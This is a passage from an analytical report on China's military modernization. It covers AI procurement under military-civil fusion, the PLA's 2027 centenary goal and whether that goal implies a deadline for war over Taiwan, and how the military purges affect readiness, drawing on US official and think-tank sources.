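The suppliers matter because the Party expects civilian technology to speed up intelligentization, under a policy it calls military-civil fusion. McFaul and his co-authors examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two AI contracts. Close to three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, most of them founded after 2010, and together they won more contracts than either the state-owned companies or the research institutes. But eleven of the fifteen biggest individual winners were state companies or defence-linked institutes.

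Liao and Arostegui were more pessimistic in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* (2026). They credited a decade of reform with visible results, including drone swarms and AI-enabled command and surveillance systems. But ten state conglomerates still dominate the industry, and private firms face complex licensing, secrecy rules and weak protection for their inventions. Oversight is also poor. By 2022, civilians on contract made up about 80% of the representatives who supervise arms manufacturers for the PLA, and many had come straight from private business with little knowledge of military procedures.

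The two accounts can both be right. CSET counted mostly small public contracts, which young software companies can compete for, while Liao and Arostegui looked at the whole industry, including the aircraft and missiles that only the conglomerates build. They also pointed out that many "private" defence firms are subsidiaries of state companies. CSET relied on what firms reported about themselves, so it may have counted some of these subsidiaries as private. Liao and Arostegui also noted that China's engineers have been slow to improve the engines of the J-20 stealth fighter, which shows why Xu called mechanization the base.

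### What repeated instructions imply

In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (2026), K. Tristan Tang argued that when the leadership keeps repeating an instruction in its five-year plans, earlier efforts have probably fallen short. His main example was the 2021 outline's instruction to modernize military theory faster, which the 2026 outline repeated and backed with a dedicated programme. He also read the new "green channels" for bringing civilian technology into the PLA as a sign that the ordinary channels had not worked well. *PLA Daily* had complained in 2019 that efforts to bring in civilian technology were slow or even stalled in some regions.

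The inference is plausible for those policies, where there is independent evidence of trouble, but it is weaker for intelligentization. A government may repeat an instruction because the work takes decades, and Tang himself noted that five-year plans always contain aims that nobody fully achieves in five years. He also listed unmanned and intelligent warfare, data resources and the intelligentized military system among the items new to Xi's five-year plans. The formula has stayed the same since 2020, but the orders under it have multiplied, so the programme seems more likely to be expanding than stalled.

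Tang warned against taking comfort from the failures. This time the leadership had issued detailed regulations alongside the plan, including rules on military theory that took effect on 1 March 2026, and he thought the recent purges might discourage officers from complying only on paper. He expected another significant leap, above all in joint operations and the use of civilian technology, if the PLA carried out more of this plan than of earlier ones. He expected this because the PLA had made substantial progress over the past decade despite the inefficiencies reported in its own newspapers.

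## What does the 2027 goal require, and is it a deadline for war over Taiwan?

In the five-year plan outline of March 2021, Chinese planners called on the PLA to 确保2027年实现建军百年奋斗目标, which Hart, Glaser and Funaiole (2021), in *China’s 2027 Goal Marks the PLA’s Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization*, translated as "ensure the achievement of the 2027 centennial military building goal". The phrase "military building" comes from 建军, which can mean founding an army as well as building one up. Xinhua's phrase, "goals for the centenary" of the PLA, is closer to the sense, since 2027 is the hundredth anniversary of the army's founding. The name is easy to confuse with the Party's "two centenary goals", which mark the centenaries of the Party in 2021 and the People's Republic in 2049.

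The phrase gives a date but doesn't say what the goal requires, so foreign readers have supplied their own interpretations. Some took 2027 as the new date for a fully modern PLA, and others took it as the date for a war over Taiwan.

### Three steps since 1997

Chinese leaders have planned military modernization in three steps since Jiang Zemin's time, and each of his successors has adjusted the plan. Hart and colleagues traced the changes.

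| Who and when | Interim dates | By mid-century |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin, 1997 | 2010: fewer troops, a more efficient structure, equipment for high-technology war. 2020: much better quality, paid for by rising budgets | Modernization of the armed forces |
| Hu Jintao, 2006 and 2012 | 2020: mechanization basically complete, major progress on informatization | An informatized army that can win informatized wars |
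| Xi Jinping, 2017 | 2020: as under Hu. 2035: modernization basically complete | A "world-class" military |
| Xi Jinping, since October 2020 | 2027: the centenary goal. 2035: as before | As before |

By late 2020, the first of Xi's target dates, 2020, had almost passed, and the defence ministry had declared mechanization basically achieved. The 2035 and mid-century goals remained, and the 2027 goal brought the number of steps back to three. On 9 March 2021, Xi told military delegates to the legislature that 2021 was the starting point of a new three-step arrangement. Senior Colonel Li Haitao of the National Defense University had already set out the sequence of 2027, 2035 and mid-century in December 2020, though with far less authority than Xi.

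Xi shortened the timetable once, in 2017, and made no comparable change in 2020. Jiang had promised a modern military by the middle of the century, and Xi moved its basic completion to 2035, about fifteen years earlier.

### Four elements and no test

The fullest public explanation of the goal came from the ministry's spokesman, Ren Guoqiang, at the briefing of 26 November 2020. He gave four elements:

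1. faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization;
2. faster modernization of military doctrine, organisation, personnel and weapons;
3. quality first, and efficient use of resources;
4. growth in defence strength and economic strength together.

Hart and colleagues pointed out that none of these was new. The fourth, for instance, is the aim of military-civil fusion. All four are general aims, and Ren attached no quantity to any of them. Intelligentization is therefore officially part of the 2027 goal, but nobody outside the leadership can say how much of it the PLA needs to meet it. An army could claim to have met the first element whether it had a few hundred small AI projects or used AI to choose targets in every brigade.

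The Pentagon's 2025 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China*, also states that Beijing "has not publicly revealed significant requirements" of the goal. Without published criteria, the Party will judge its own success, and it has a strong incentive to announce that it succeeded. Hart and colleagues expected a military parade in Beijing for the PLA's centenary, only weeks before the next Party congress. They recalled that Xi had declared "complete victory" over extreme poverty in February 2021, ahead of the Party's own centenary. The Party will therefore very likely announce in August 2027 that the PLA has reached its goal, but the announcement will reveal little about the PLA.

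### Did 2027 replace 2035?

The claim that China aimed to fully modernize its military by 2027 began on the day the plenum closed. *China vows to build ‘fully modern army’ by 2027*, in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, described a new goal of a modern military and cited analysts who said China wanted an army on a par with America's by then. Three days later the *Hindustan Times* reported plans for parity as fact. In spring 2021 Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who knows China well, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "Beijing now intends to complete its military modernization program by 2027".

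The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an early correction based on the Chinese communiqué. The plenum had proposed to "accelerate" (加快) military modernization, as Chinese leaders had often done before, but gave no new date for finishing it. The centenary goal came at the end of a long list of tasks that included Party control, training and preparation for war. According to the article, the mistake was understandable, partly because *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, had also made it in English.

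Hart and colleagues had better evidence five months later, when the March 2021 plan outline listed the centenary goal for 2027 and kept 2035 as the date for basic modernization. If the 2027 goal had replaced the 2035 one, the planners would have had no reason to keep the later date.

The rebuttal is convincing, and later statements support it. In July 2026 Xi asked for "decisive progress" towards basic modernization, which would be a strange request if the PLA had to complete the whole programme within thirteen months. The specialists who rejected the press claim disagreed about how much the new date mattered. Soon after the plenum, the Lowy Institute quoted Taylor Fravel as writing that "so far it does not appear to constitute a new benchmark". Hart and colleagues, however, accepted it as a real short-term milestone.

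Their title goes a little too far in denying "an expedited military modernization". Two of Ren's four elements begin with "accelerating", so the leadership did want the PLA to move faster, even though the finishing date did not change. They also worked from published sources, which cannot rule out a secret order with a firmer deadline. The Taiwan reading is based on claims about such an order.

### "Ready by 2027"

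No public formulation of the centenary goal mentions Taiwan. The closest is the 2020 communiqué's call to improve the strategic ability to defend China's "sovereignty, security and development interests". Beijing considers Taiwan a matter of sovereignty, but it uses this phrase about nearly everything the PLA does.

US officials made the link between the 2027 goal and Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the threat to Taiwan could become real within six years, a period that journalists and officials soon called the "Davidson window". In February 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion", and that the CIA knew this "as a matter of intelligence" (quoted in Altman 2026, *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is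 Growing*).

The Pentagon's report of December 2025 has the most detail. According to the Department of Defense, an enlarged meeting of the Central Military Commission set the goal internally in late 2019, about a year before the public heard of it. The PLA has since tied the goal to three "strategic capabilities":

| Capability | What the Pentagon thinks it requires |
|---|---|
| Strategic decisive victory (战略决胜) | Winning a war at acceptable cost, probably one over Taiwan in which the United States takes part |
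| Strategic counterbalance (战略制衡) | Enough nuclear and other strategic weapons to deter or restrain American intervention |
| Strategic deterrence and control (战略慑控) | Enough force to stop other countries from joining in or exploiting the war |

These are abilities rather than a war plan, and the PLA could acquire all three without using them. The Pentagon also hedges its interpretation in the body of its report, where the strategy chapter says what each capability "likely requires" and that the PLA "probably" has Taiwan in mind. The executive summary drops these hedges and says that by the end of 2027 China expects "to be able to fight and win a war on Taiwan", which is the only version most newspaper readers will have seen.

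If the goal dates from late 2019, it is older than Xi's July 2020 speech on integrated development. The leadership may then have added Ren's first element, which refers to intelligentization, to a goal it had already set for other reasons. None of the three capabilities is specifically about AI. The Pentagon's account brings in AI through Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which PLA writers have called their "core operational concept" since 2021. The idea is to join the sensors, command posts and weapons of all the services in one network, use AI to search the data for weak points in the American system, and strike those points with whatever force is best placed. This resembles the attack on the warship among freighters, but on the scale of a whole campaign.

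The Pentagon also thinks the commission began revising its military strategic guidelines in late 2022, after the Party congress at which Xi told the PLA to study intelligentized warfare. It expects only minor changes, including renewed attention to intelligentization and competition with the United States. Even the Pentagon, the American agency most inclined to see urgency in Chinese plans, does not believe AI has caused a new strategy.

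Andrew Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, called the Pentagon's report the clearest account yet of the 2027 goal. He described the goal as a requirement for capabilities and as "a waypoint to a waypoint", with 2035 and 2049 still to come. He summarised four ways the Pentagon thinks Beijing might use or threaten force: pressure short of war, missile and air strikes, a blockade, and a landing. The landing would be the hardest. The Pentagon also doubts that the Chinese services could coordinate their strikes and assess the damage quickly enough. Intelligentization should speed up damage assessment, among other tasks.

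### The assessment of March 2026

Three months later, in their annual review of threats, the American intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders did "not currently plan" to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no date for unification (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). According to the agencies, Chinese leaders prefer to get Taiwan without force, and Chinese officials know that a landing would be extremely difficult and could easily fail, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies also wrote that the PLA was still preparing to take the island if ordered to, and was making "steady but uneven" progress.

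The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) said the agencies appeared to "walk back" the Pentagon's projection and noted that they had not explained their reasoning. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, wrote that the assessment contradicted a widespread interpretation of what Burns had said. Liang's wording is more careful, because the assessment does not contradict Burns's actual words. Burns described an order to be ready, and the agencies said China had no plan to attack. Both can be true, and so can the Pentagon's claim that the PLA must be able to win by the end of 2027.

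Even a leader who hopes never to invade Taiwan has reason to order the PLA to be ready. The Pentagon cites Chinese media that linked the 2027 goal to forcing Taiwan's leaders to negotiate on Beijing's terms, and a threat to invade is useful in negotiations only if the other side believes the PLA could carry it out. That ability would also make it easier for Beijing to choose war later. The agencies qualified their judgment with "currently", and three of the factors they said Beijing would weigh can change within a year: the PLA's readiness, politics in Taiwan and the likelihood of American intervention.

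The Washington Times (2026) reported that China experts called the assessment faulty. Its timing also raised suspicion, since President Trump was about to visit Beijing and had taken a more conciliatory tone towards China. But in December, under the same president, the Pentagon had published much harsher wording in a report whose preface called relations with China stronger than they had been in many years. Politics may have affected the emphasis of either document, but it does not explain why both are compatible with Burns's 2023 statement, made under a different president.

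A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check any of this. The public record contains a date, Ren's four elements and the surrounding Party language. Outsiders know about the order to prepare for an invasion and the commission's 2019 meeting only from American officials. Burns and the Pentagon may have relied on the same intelligence, in which case their agreement adds little. The order still quite probably exists, because a CIA director stated it as knowledge and because preparing for a war over Taiwan has long been the PLA's main task. There is no public evidence of a decision to attack in 2027.

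### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials and state media reject the American view in general terms. Soon after the plenum, Liu's *China Daily* opinion article *Military development to promote peace* (2020) presented the 2027 goal as a way to protect China's security and promote world stability. Xinhua's *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026) took the same line that August. It describes China's defence policy as "defensive" and China as the only major power committed to peaceful development in both its constitution and its ruling party's charter. The long article covers the PLA's progress and readiness but never uses the word "Taiwan". Beijing also routinely denounces the Pentagon's reports as false and exaggerated, as Erickson noted.

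The State Council's Taiwan Affairs Office said in 2025 that peaceful unification remains China's basic policy, after the premier's annual report to the legislature left out the phrase "peaceful unification". By the Department of Defense's own count, the phrase had appeared in only one of the last five reports, so its absence in 2025 was normal, though the department treated such omissions as signs of growing pressure on Taiwan. China has never renounced the use of force. Trump has said that Xi promised not to attack Taiwan while Trump is president, but according to Reuters, Beijing has never confirmed this.

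These replies leave the main question open. Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would call a war over it a defence of sovereignty, so it could order preparations for an invasion and still call its policy defensive.

### Eight months before the anniversary

At the Politburo study session of 30 July 2026, with a year to go, Xi was still urging the PLA to meet the centenary goal. China Daily's *Xi* (2026), the fullest English account, reports that he wanted more military use of unmanned intelligent technologies and more work on the network information system, in order "to gradually build an intelligent military system". He did not ask for that system to be ready by 2027.

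He also called for "unremitting efforts" against corruption and closer supervision of major projects. *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (Torode, 2026) quotes his warning that "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command". By then the purges had gone on for three years. Li Shangfu lost his posts as defence minister and commission member in October 2023, probably over corruption in weapons buying. Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the PLA's political work, was suspended in November 2024, and General He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission, had stopped appearing at important meetings by early 2025. Investigators also removed officers in every service and theater command, most of all in the Rocket Force, and pursued executives of companies that build missiles, aircraft and ships.

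The physical damage the Pentagon mentions includes missile silos with faulty lids and a new submarine that possibly sank beside its pier. In March 2024 He Weidong complained of substandard equipment and of false reports to senior leaders, before he too fell from power. False reports are a particular problem for the 2027 goal because it has no public test, so Xi has to rely on his own officers to tell him whether the PLA has met it.

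Analysts disagree about how the purges affect readiness. The Pentagon expected short-term disruption but thought the PLA might emerge more disciplined and capable. Its previous report gives this some support, since it judged that the investigation had probably led the Rocket Force to repair the silos. Erickson agreed and warned readers not to overlook the PLA's progress because of the turmoil, although he thought some of the benefits might arrive only after 2027. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London was more pessimistic. According to Torode, it found in February 2026 that the purges had hampered readiness and left serious deficiencies in the command structure.

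The gloomier view of China's readiness for 2027 is better supported. The Pentagon's latest report covers the leadership only up to early 2025, when three of the Central Military Commission's seven members were out or under suspicion. Two more have gone since, leaving Xi and Zhang Shengmin. A silo can be repaired in months, but a general needs years of practice to run a landing with ships, aircraft and missiles from several services, and no serving Chinese commander has fought a major war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer edition since 23 December, when the last one came out later in the year than any before it.

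Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, played down the date at a defence forum in California on 5 December 2026. He said he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date", and that any Chinese declaration of readiness would be "more or less a political declaration". He thought the PLA was already prepared for a war that Beijing felt forced to fight, and had been preparing for one that it could choose to fight. He was more interested in Chinese leaders' confidence, which he thought was growing.
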